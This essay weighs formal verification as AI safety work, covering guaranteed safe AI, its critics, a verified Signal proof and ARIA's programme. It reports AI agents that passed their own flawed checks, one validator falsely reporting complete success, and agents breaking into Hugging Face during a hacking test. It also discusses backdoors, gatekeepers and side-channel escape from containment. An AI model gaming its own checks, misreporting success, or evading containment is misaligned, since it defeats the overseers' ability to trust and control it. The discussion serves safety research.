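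The specialists rated some security problems, including protecting model weights and supply chain integrity, as very important but hard to make progress on. Proofs could help with some of these. For example, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that use formal methods, strict partitioning and one-way data devices to protect AI models from hostile states. If proofs became much easier, such problems should score higher on tractability and move up the ranking.

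Some public money, however, has gone to formal methods. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) argues in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* that strong enough guarantees could let people trust AI in areas where a human now has to oversee every step. Half of the programme funds long-term research on the foundations of AI-assisted formal methods, and the other half pays teams to apply methods that already work to important practical problems. ARIA explicitly accepts that the foundational research may fail, because success would greatly extend what formal methods can do.

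### The calculation with invented numbers

In an interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano described the value of alignment work as a product. One factor is the share of the future's expected value that people would lose by getting alignment wrong, and the other is how much that loss responds to extra effort. The career arguments about verification also depend on what other people will do, which the IAPS ranking leaves out. A simple version that includes it is

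leverage = I × D × N,

where I is the importance of the problem on a scale from 0 to 100, D is the chance that one more person-year of work is decisive, and N is the share of that work that others would not do anyway.

All the numbers in this table are invented, to show how the reasoning works:

| Work | I | D | N | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment experiments | 50 | 0.2% | 40% | 0.04 |
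| Verification at the old cost | 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005 |
| Verification, with everything 100 times cheaper | 10 | 10% | 50% | 0.5 |
| The same, but others now do most of it | 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Verification, with only the proofs cheaper | 10 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.01 |

When verification takes as much labour as it used to, experiments have eight times its leverage, so an alignment researcher should do experiments even though verification is useful and fairly neglected. If a person-year produces 100 times as much verification, D rises from 0.1 to about 10 per cent. Verification then has more than twelve times the leverage of experiments, although judgments of its importance have not changed. The seL4 team expected the proof of a new kernel to take six person-years, which a hundredfold saving would reduce to about three weeks of work.

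The table's last two rows show how verification's advantage could shrink or disappear again. When proofs take less work, they attract other people, and if those people would do 95 per cent of the work anyway, verification is only slightly ahead of experiments. It falls behind if only the proofs become easier. If half the work in a verification project is deciding what to prove and under what assumptions, reducing the other half by a factor of 100 only cuts the total roughly in half, so D rises to just 0.2 per cent. With these numbers, verification overtakes experiments only if the specification takes less than about 12 per cent of the original work. This illustrates Christiano's point about contracts, and for AI systems the specification is likely to take far more than that.

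Experiments can become easier too, so what matters is how much easier proofs become by comparison. Dougherty wrote in an earlier comment that a lot depended on whether engineering could make a theory competitive by improving it tenfold or more. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving is now betting that AI will be unusually helpful for theory. According to Reed, Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to bring together mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists and to use AI heavily, because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. Resolution also values negative results, since a proof that an approach to alignment can't work could justify slowing down or moving resources elsewhere.

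Some specialists already claim that verification is now worth the effort, though how much that effort has fallen is a separate question. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues from one researcher's experience that machine verification has gone from an overhead to a necessity for productive work with AI.

### Whether others will do the work anyway

The factor N is the easiest to check empirically, because much verification work happens without alignment researchers. Academic and industrial groups built the field of neural network verification largely on their own. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The Great Security Update*, Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services and Kathleen Fisher of RAND discuss using formal methods to protect critical infrastructure from attackers equipped with AI. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence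 for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) concerns a US workshop in August 2026 on using formal methods to secure AI systems in defence and infrastructure. In *Science of Safe AI* (2025), academic researchers ask how to certify AI systems for different kinds of safety guarantee.

Most of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, so it can't show that people who left verification to others in 2018 or 2021 had good reasons at the time. They did know about the aircraft networks and Amazon's use of TLA+.

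Markets don't reliably reward proofs, however. *Why theorems* compares two blockchains, which are shared ledgers that often hold large sums of money. Ethereum developed quickly and without much theory, and has lost hundreds of millions of dollars to security failures, including hacks. A group that split off from it built Cardano, which is friendlier to formal verification. If customers valued proofs enough to pay for them, Cardano should have overtaken Ethereum, but it hasn't. This one comparison isn't conclusive, since Ethereum's head start may explain the result, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who needs a proof will pay for one.

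Other researchers also put much more effort into some parts of the work than into others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, on formal verification of the plans that language-model agents make. Only runtime monitoring, in which a program checks an agent's actions as it works, has demonstrated use in real products, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps at a time. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably get the agents to complete their tasks safely.

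According to the review, specification is a bottleneck that has received too little attention from researchers. Programs that translate ordinary language into formal requirements usually produce well-formed formulas, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning, so a verifier may prove something nobody asked for. Companies have commercial reasons to make provers faster and to secure their own servers. They have less reason to work out what should have to be proved about an AI system before people trust it, so someone who knows both verification and alignment could probably contribute most there.

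## The case for returning to proofs, and its critics

The arguments about leverage treat verification as useful work that other people can do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made a much stronger claim, that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI more capable than people. Max Tegmark had helped write the 2015 agenda, and Steve Omohundro is an AI safety researcher. In 2024 they set out the broader proposal for guaranteed safe AI with 15 others, including Stuart Russell, Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. Critics replied that the environment assumption φ never matches the world exactly, so a proof can't guarantee what an AI system will do there.

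### What proofs offer against an adversary

The limits of testing matter most when someone is looking for a flaw. If one input in a billion makes a system do something disastrous, 10 million ordinary uses have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and a very capable one may find the harmful input almost immediately. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a model could also contain a planted backdoor that makes it behave badly when given a secret input. Finding the backdoor without knowing the secret would be as hard as breaking a good code.

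People can also check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it in a minute, whoever supplied it. Formal proofs work the same way. Metamath, a system for machine-checked mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python that can check any proof from the axioms of ZFC. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want AI systems to write proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Even if a hostile AI system wrote both the code and the proof, people would need to understand only the specification and the checker. Readers of a test report, by contrast, have to trust the people who chose and ran the tests.

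Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety requires proof. This is a different result from the incompleteness theorem that caused MIRI so much trouble. The completeness theorem states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI system may find.

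This argument is about whether a proof exists, but engineers need one they can find. For a finite machine, a proof could check every state, but even a machine with 300 bits of memory has far too many states to check. A system may therefore have no flaw for an attacker to find, even if nobody ever proves it safe. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro later made the more modest claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. This claim is about how people build software, and the 144 defects that verification exposed in seL4's code are some evidence for it.

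Tegmark and Omohundro propose to prove things about ordinary programs rather than large neural networks, which they consider too messy. They expect the powerful systems in use to be mostly such programs. A network would learn a task, and AI would then turn what the network had learned into code that people can verify. They think this need not make the system worse, because they attribute the success of networks to being easy to train rather than to being hard to understand. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The evidence so far supports his doubt, since Gross and colleagues could not fully explain how a transformer with 8,300 parameters copies numbers.

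Omohundro also describes a design that leaves the network unchanged. The network must supply a proof that its proposed action meets the specification, and a simple program called the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. MIRI's researchers had used nearly the same arrangement for their untrusted suggester, but Omohundro's system doesn't have to approve its own successor, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle.

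### From a DNA order to a guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI pairs an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the notation of the 2015 agenda, the safety specification is ψ and the world model is a very detailed φ, which describes the effects of anything the system might output. One of the eight examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, which people can use to make medicines or pathogens.

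Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system to design a DNA sequence for a new enzyme. The system proposes one, and it doesn't matter how it arrived at it. The world model, which relates molecular structure to disease, gives a range for the probability that someone could use this sequence to cause serious harm. It gives a range because nobody knows enough to give a single figure. The specification, which ideally reflects a public decision about acceptable risk, requires the probability to be below one in a million. The verifier works out the highest value that the model allows. If this is 3 in 10 million, the verifier issues a certificate and the machine makes the DNA. If it is 1 in 1,000, the machine refuses, even if the sequence is in fact harmless. (The paper describes the parts of this system but gives no figures, so these are only illustrations.)

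The certificate is only as good as the model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong about this kind of sequence. The most anyone can then conclude is that the risk is below about 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times the limit. The paper gives a related formula for systems that act repeatedly. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will be safe in the world for n steps with a probability of at least

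(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. A proof about the AI system doesn't supply ε, so people have to estimate it, usually from how often the model has been wrong before. By the rule of three, they would need about 3 million steps without an error to show that ε is below one in a million. The approach is therefore still subject to the limits of testing. Its advantage is that people test the model rather than the AI system, and can reuse the model for the next system.

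Supporters hope to keep ε small by making the model conservative instead of exact. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, gives the example of a model that only sets an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature. The bound can be correct even if the model can't predict the exact temperature. People are harder to predict than temperatures, so a model can list everything a person might do and leave the verifier to check every case.

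Caution has a drawback here, as it did with DeepMind's interval method. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time for anyone closer than that. At 10 metres per second it covers that distance in one second, and in that second someone who runs at 3 metres per second can get into its path from 3 metres away. A car proven never to hit anyone, whatever they do, would therefore have to slow down for everybody within about 3 metres of its path, which on a city street is nearly everyone. If the engineers assume instead that people stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but φ will sometimes be false.

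### Dickson's five limits

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against these proposals in a 2024 essay. One of his main examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to prove that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. At those rates, 50 of every 100 missions would fail, and perfect proofs about the software would save at most 10 of them.

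Saving 10 missions in 100 is very valuable, but it doesn't guarantee success. The figures also don't apply directly to AI, because nobody attacks a Mars lander. If an attacker can reach a system only over the internet, a software flaw may be the only way in, and correct software then removes nearly all the risk. But closing one way in may achieve almost nothing if the attacker has four others.

Dickson lists five limits. The most basic is that proofs are about symbols, so at best they will give people guarantees about rough models of an AI system's physical behaviour, over short periods. His example is self-driving cars, which still come without a proof that they won't crash, even though lives and a lot of money depend on them. He adds that if such proofs were remotely practical, they would be so valuable that several would already exist. But Cardano's failure to overtake Ethereum suggests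 that buyers don't always pay for proofs, which weakens this inference.

Both sides cite bridges as an example. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson points out that structural engineers use their models to estimate how much a bridge can bear, and don't claim to prove that it will stand. The history of bridges is therefore good evidence that theory improves safety, but it doesn't especially support the case for proofs.

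Two of Dickson's limits concern what a world model would have to contain. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body over a period of years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, it isn't clear whose mind to model, because a chatbot's reply may end up anywhere. The simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

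The fourth limit is that AI won't help with any of this in time. Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but he considers models and specifications the harder part. Experts have already put millions of hours into models of physics and biology, so he doubts that AI at the level of a human expert would transform them, and he thinks superintelligence would arrive too late to be useful. This is the least secure of the five limits because it is a forecast about AI progress, which could be wrong even if he is right about proofs.

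Dickson's last limit is the difficulty of confirming that a proof applies to a particular machine. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer has to know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't even see the machine running it. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

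### Narrower questions

Dickson's case is strongest against the broadest claims. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesizers would not operate without a proof of safety, and that anyone who wants to be sure their AGI never lies should run only versions that provably never lie. Hatfield-Dodds said the DNA proposal amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body is.

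Ammann replied that researchers don't need to simulate a whole body and could check only whether a virus can enter a human cell. They would model every pairing of a protein that the virus's genes code for with a protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. This check is far easier than simulating a body, but Ammann admits that the full screening system she has in mind is too hard for now. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies and miss a sequence that codes for a poison instead of a virus.

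Some versions of the proposal don't require the machine to understand biology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The machine would check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers would prove that it never makes anything on the list. Because such a list misses new dangers, a stricter option is the one Omohundro prefers, in which the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has permitted, though this delays new research until the board has reviewed it. In both cases people decide what is dangerous, and the proof only ensures that the machine follows their decision.

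Omohundro says he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should judge which sequences are safe. Readers can easily take their paper to propose this, though, and the DNA example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does call for a model of disease. The critics were right about the broad claims but did not refute the narrow ones.

Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper, and he wants verification to be part of a portfolio of methods. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he complained that supporters switch between the broad and narrow claims. They talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the method is feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when discussing why it matters. He also called the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less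 than a year old and several funded projects, including some in a British government programme built on these ideas, would test the proposal.

One of supporters' two arguments for wider claims is that an AI system couldn't carry out a complicated plan against people if the world were too chaotic to model, so any AI powerful enough to be a serious danger would show that good models are possible. But a world model has to be right about every plan the system might try, while the system needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way.

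Their other argument, which they also make for written specifications, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and theirs at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't justify the word "guaranteed". One commenter who works on the agenda considers the name a misnomer, because the method supplies a few layers of protection among others. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argued that the plan to monitor systems for signs that the model is wrong would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. He goes too far here, because people have good reason to keep checking φ if a guarantee depends on it.

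### Where the objection holds

False assumptions about the world are a manageable problem for software, because the assumptions in φ cover the machine a program runs on and what its users can do, and engineers know both fairly well. Sometimes they also already have most of the specification. When an AI system translates a C program into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws, the C program can serve as the specification. A false φ can still make a correct proof useless. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Engineers could have proved that no missile would launch without the right code, but they would have had to assume that nobody could guess it.

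Hardware is harder, and Omohundro now sees much of the promise there. A chip could stop working after a certain date or outside a certain area. It could also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, so that whoever issues the tokens can shut down every system that depends on them. These requirements are easy to state, and they apply whatever the AI system is trying to do. They would also help with another of Hatfield-Dodds's doubts, because they would limit both AI systems that only answer questions and AI systems that act. He argues that a short loop can turn the first kind into the second, because someone can ask the system for the best next action, pass the answer to a robot, and repeat.

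The objection has some force for chips, though, because they are physical objects. Omohundro describes engineering as a stack of models, in which a chip's logic depends on its layout, and its layout on the physics of its materials. An attack called Rowhammer uses the physics to get around the logic. By accessing one row of a memory chip over and over, a program can change data in the next row, which the chip's logic doesn't allow it to touch. seL4's proof that one program can't alter another's data assumes that this never happens. Omohundro thinks the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary, and a model that is good enough against an ordinary person may fail against a powerful AI system that looks for its faults. Limits on a chip's location have a similar weakness. Even if engineers prove that a chip runs only when its GPS receiver reports a permitted place, someone could still send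 the receiver a false signal.

Dickson is therefore right that claims about hardware need inspection as well as proof, but such claims can still be checked. As *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out, countries ratified several nuclear treaties largely because they could verify each other's activities. Cryptographic methods can also show which program a chip is running, as long as the inspectors have reason to trust the chip.

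For physical outcomes, the strength of the objection depends largely on how well people understand the process and how far into the future the proof must extend. Braking distances are simple enough to model. Ammann's example of a workable simplification is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs to the simulation made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody had a certified limit on the errors this introduced, so the robot is better evidence for good engineering than for guarantees. Nobody has a model good enough to prove what an arbitrary new DNA sequence would do to a human body, so the objection holds in full there.

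It also holds for nearly everything that depends on what individual people believe or decide. If a model includes everything a person might do after reading an answer, it will include harm after almost any answer, so the verifier will reject almost every answer. Ammann accepts that the method doesn't suit such problems, but she describes a way to use a manipulative AI system without modelling people. The system may answer a question only if it can prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then choose only whether to answer, so it can influence people with at most one bit of information per question. (A commenter noted that it might convey more through how long it takes to reply.) This would work for finding the factors of 8,051, if the smaller one must be listed first. It wouldn't work for medical advice or a letter to a friend, because there are many good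 ways to write either.

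## What AI-written proofs have changed

Several judgments against verification depended on how much labour a proof takes. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and anyone choosing a research field in 2018 or 2021 had to plan around figures like that. By November 2026, AI agents were writing proofs about widely used software in weeks. These proofs concern ordinary programs, since nobody has managed to scale proofs to large language models.

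### The Signal proof

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system for people and AI agents to verify software together. The researchers had used it on libsignal, the code library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks, and DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri called it the first time anyone had verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method. Kohli, who was also the first author of DeepMind's 2019 programme for verified neural networks, has returned to proofs, but now for ordinary code.

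Before two people can exchange private messages, their phones need a shared secret that nobody else has. PQXDH, a part of the protocol, sets this up even if one phone is offline. It is designed to keep the secret safe from an attacker who records the traffic now and gets a quantum computer later.

Another part, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys that encrypt the messages. Suppose each key comes from applying a function H to the previous one, so k₂ = H(k₁) and k₃ = H(k₂), and nobody can run H backwards in practice. A thief who steals k₃ can't recover k₁ or k₂, so earlier messages stay private. But the thief can compute k₄ and every later key. The phones therefore also keep mixing in fresh secrets, which lock the thief out if the thief no longer has access to the phone.

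People can state such requirements in logic. DeepMind's researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini model then wrote the proofs in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of proof for the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to show that the program compiled for an Arm processor implements it. Because the proof covers the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 team had needed a further two person-years to achieve the same.

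### What the theorem takes on trust

Lean checks every step, so nobody has to read all 6.5 million lines. But Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the result depends on about 26,000 lines that state the requirements and describe how the machine works, and people have to trust those. They are about three times as long as seL4's C code. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours to read them carefully, which is more than six working weeks and longer than the project took.

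The agents had also drafted formal descriptions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. These descriptions are part of φ, the assumptions about the environment. If an instruction is described incorrectly, the theorem is about a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

The proof represents low-level cryptographic functions by contracts, as Dafny does with the routines a program calls. For the ratchet described above, this would mean assuming that nobody can run H backwards. Mathematicians have never proved this of any function, so proofs about practical encryption have to assume something like it. PQXDH is designed to keep messages confidential from anyone with a quantum computer, but it still relies on older cryptography to confirm who is at the other end.

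DeepMind didn't verify the whole Signal app either. Tom's Hardware points out that if somebody added code that copied every message, a proof of this sort probably wouldn't catch it.

The researchers tested whether the system could tell good code from bad by putting two defects that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the agents proved that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failed search for a proof of security, and it gives some protection against a specification as weak as the 0 ≤ y in the Dafny example. Still, two defects are a small sample, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

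According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered, whereas verification had exposed 144 defects in seL4. One likely reason is that specialists had already studied Signal closely. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH from 2023. Cryspen then worked with Signal on a new ratchet from the start of its design. DeepMind's proof therefore gave Signal's users more confidence in code that was already good.

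### How much labour the agents saved

| | seL4 (2009) | Signal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | Core cryptographic code of libsignal, as compiled for Arm |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | Four weeks, at an undisclosed cost |
| Main assumptions | Compiler, hardware, assembly code and cache management are correct | Descriptions of processor and Linux are accurate, cryptographic functions meet their contracts |

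The labour saved by finishing in four weeks, rather than spending 20 person-years, depends on the size of the team. Ten people working full time for four weeks would spend about 0.8 person-years, and 50 people would spend nearly four. A fairer comparison is with the six person-years that the seL4 team expected a second kernel to need. DeepMind also had a head start from the Signal Foundation's own verification work. The labour may therefore have fallen by a factor of eight or by less than two, and the team will have spent some of its savings in wages on computing. The calendar time still fell a great deal, which matters for software that changes every few months.

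Two other projects suggest similar time savings. In slides from Lean FRO (2026), Lean's developers describe a proof about the Move programming language that took 27 working days with AI, against an estimate of five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI made the work four or five times faster. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The original work took six years, according to Tom's Hardware, but the agents had the finished compiler to copy from.

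The researchers on the Signal project wrote that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Even if proofs now took no effort, the total work would fall by less than half, which is a reason to expect smaller reductions in work from now on. The researchers also found that trying to write specifications for real code was a "stress test for the literature".

### When the agents check their own work

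An AI system that writes both a specification and its proof can succeed by choosing an easy specification. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri told Wired that he wanted to avoid this, and compared it to writing and then sitting one's own exam.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows that the danger is real. In it, AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, built programs to check the answers of automatic solvers such as Z3. A solver is a large program that may have bugs, so it is safer to have it supply a certificate that a smaller, verified program can check. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust.

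Some of this work was wrong even though the agents' own checks had passed. One validator reported complete success, but it interpreted formulas in a way that allowed a false proof. In another case, a set of tests missed three deliberately broken versions of a program that reads input. One checker had passed verification, but the part that displayed its result could print the wrong verdict. The researchers concluded that only checks the agents can't influence count as evidence. They no longer had to trust the agents' code, tests and reports, but they still had to trust the specifications, which no tool can check for them.

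This leaves a division of labour that companies can already use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how their firm, Runtime Verification, handles cryptographic code from real products. Existing programs translate the code from Rust into Lean, shared libraries supply the mathematical requirements, and AI provers from two other companies, Harmonic and Logical Intelligence, work on the proofs. It is less clear what customers would pay for such work. DeepMind did the Signal project for free and hasn't said whether it plans to sell verification, so there is no price to compare with seL4's $362 per line.

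### Proofs for the software around AI

By 2025, Quinn Dougherty had given up on certifying trained networks and wanted to verify the software that AI systems run on and the software they might attack.

One of his examples is SSH, the program that engineers use to control computers remotely. A researcher who works on containing untrustworthy AI had told him that their plans relied heavily on SSH and asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. Another example is power grids. Protecting a grid against ordinary criminals justifies a certain amount of spending, but spending more could be worthwhile if the attacker is a highly capable AI system that has copied itself out of a company's servers.

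Dougherty also supports an arrangement close to Omohundro's gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act only if it supplies a proof. He accepts that a sufficiently capable system could probably still escape through side channels, such as the time a program takes to reply. He is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. He therefore treats verification as one of several layers of protection, and expects most of the work to be long hours of engineering that requires few new ideas.

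Some evidence suggests that this kind of hardening works. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems with verified components, including a helicopter built to carry people. They did not compromise the verified components, which included seL4. Companies have also begun to verify the basic parts that other software relies on. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs in Lean about new cryptographic code for a library used across Windows and the Azure cloud service.

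In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Proofs about software could rule out some of the faults that make such a break-in possible, such as a coding error in the program that isolates the agents or a server that mishandles a malformed request. A proof is less useful if an engineer leaves a network connection open or gives the agents a password they shouldn't have. The isolating program would still meet its specification, and a proof would help only if the specification also covered the settings and passwords. These proofs also wouldn't stop the agents from trying to break in, which depends on how developers train them.

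### ARIA's change of course

The British research agency ARIA has moved in the same direction with Safeguarded AI, its £59 million programme. David Dalrymple, its first director, set out the original plan. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted a guarantee for every plausible starting condition, which no test can give. One of his sample specifications for an AI controller amounts to this:

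P(someone comes to harm who would not have if the controller had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

A power cut at a hospital counts against the controller only if the controller caused it, not if a storm would have cut the power whatever the controller did. A controller that never does anything meets this requirement, so the plan also called for specifications of success at the task. To check the requirement, the verifier needs a model of the grid good enough to calculate what would have happened under a different decision.

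Each of the programme's three strands was meant to refute a sceptical claim. One would develop tools for writing models and specifications, to show that safety in the real world could be formally specified. A machine-learning strand was meant to show that an AI system with proven safety limits could outperform existing ones. The third would develop applications in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, to show that organisations would use such systems. Dalrymple also hoped that AI developers worldwide might agree to use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. He thought they might if the safe route took less than 15 years and produced more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

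ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had intended to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, and had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear in ordinary models, so he saw much less value in a special team. When he told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants, one asked why they didn't stop at once, and they did.

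ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA says this depended partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which events had since disproved. Existing projects could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

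Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she moves the £18 million to the tools and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to damage, starting with cybersecurity. By November it was funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Under a further call for proposals, teams are to work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack whatever they verify. This is sensible, since an attacker may find that the verifier relied on a false assumption.

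The new plan is much less ambitious about AI itself. The first thesis was about when anyone should use a powerful AI system, and the second is mostly about using such systems to secure other things. ARIA gave urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for the change, and Ammann still hopes to return to energy and transport later, so the change shouldn't be read as an admission that nobody can model the physical world. But it leaves the most disputed part of the proposal largely untested.

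### Three old predictions

In 2020, Rohin Shah thought that proof assistants mostly automated trivial details. That was a reasonable description of the tools at the time, but people who assumed that automation would stay behind human provers were wrong. No group of experts could have written the Signal proofs by hand in four weeks. That speed is impressive even though the total of 6.5 million lines exaggerates the achievement, since some of the proofs are probably longer than they need to be. Asya Bergal, who could imagine proof assistants becoming faster than pen and paper, made the better forecast.

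In 2024 Andrew Dickson made a more careful prediction, that AI would help with proofs but not much with models and specifications. He was right about the proofs, and right that specifications would then become the main difficulty. But AI models helped write the specifications for Signal, and agents drafted the description of an Arm processor. The processor was a relatively easy case, because engineers design processors to match a manual. Dickson's examples were viruses, human bodies and people's beliefs, which have no manual. ARIA's original plan would have tested his prediction on problems in between, such as electricity grids. The evidence so far doesn't settle how much AI can reduce the difficulty of writing specifications.

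In 2021 Dougherty doubted that verification experts could change what AI companies do. Since then, such experts have gained a good deal of influence over security. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA, and Signal's chief technology officer publicly welcomed DeepMind's result. But Dougherty's estimate concerned existential risk from AI and set aside careers in information security. His pessimism on that question still looks justified, because no AI company has to prove anything about a model before releasing it, and ARIA has lowered its hopes for an agreement that would change this.

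The Signal case also supports the argument that others would do the work. By June 2026 Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation had joined Signal and Lean's developers in a public project, Signal Shot, to verify the protocol and its Rust code. Five months later Google, one of the largest AI companies, announced proofs about much the same software. Some of the earlier effort may have helped, but a donor who funded the whole proof would have paid for work that Google was willing to do for free.

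### What earlier investment would have bought

If alignment funders had spent far more on verification between 2017 and 2023, finished proofs would have been the least durable thing they bought. At seL4's cost per line, the entire $6.5 million of the first round of 2015 grants would have paid for about 18,000 lines of verified code, or two kernels of seL4's size. Software also changes after it is verified. Signal published PQXDH in 2023 and announced its post-quantum ratchet in 2025, so even a well-maintained proof about its 2018 code would have missed much of what DeepMind verified.

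Research on automatic provers would probably have become outdated too. ARIA set money aside for specialised machine learning in 2024 and decided less than two years later that general models would make that work unnecessary. A prover from 2019 would have had even less chance of remaining useful. Human-written proofs are the main exception, because AI models learn from examples. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train future models on verified software and the tools for checking it, so a larger stock of human proofs might have led to good AI provers somewhat earlier.

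Proof assistants and their libraries last longer. DeepMind's agents could write in Lean because other people had spent years building it, and Klaus and colleagues relied on existing translation programs and libraries of specifications. Even work in a different proof assistant kept some of its value, because *CompCert4Lean* shows that agents could move it to Lean in weeks. But most of these tools were built without money from alignment funders. Extra money would have improved them or made them available a few years sooner.

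Training people now looks like a better investment. Experts reviewed every specification in the Signal project, and specialists had already improved PQXDH before AI agents could do such work. It takes years to learn to notice what a specification leaves out. Someone who started a doctorate in 2018 would be ready now, when that skill is scarce. Some of these people would have joined technology companies, but companies that deploy AI agents need them too.

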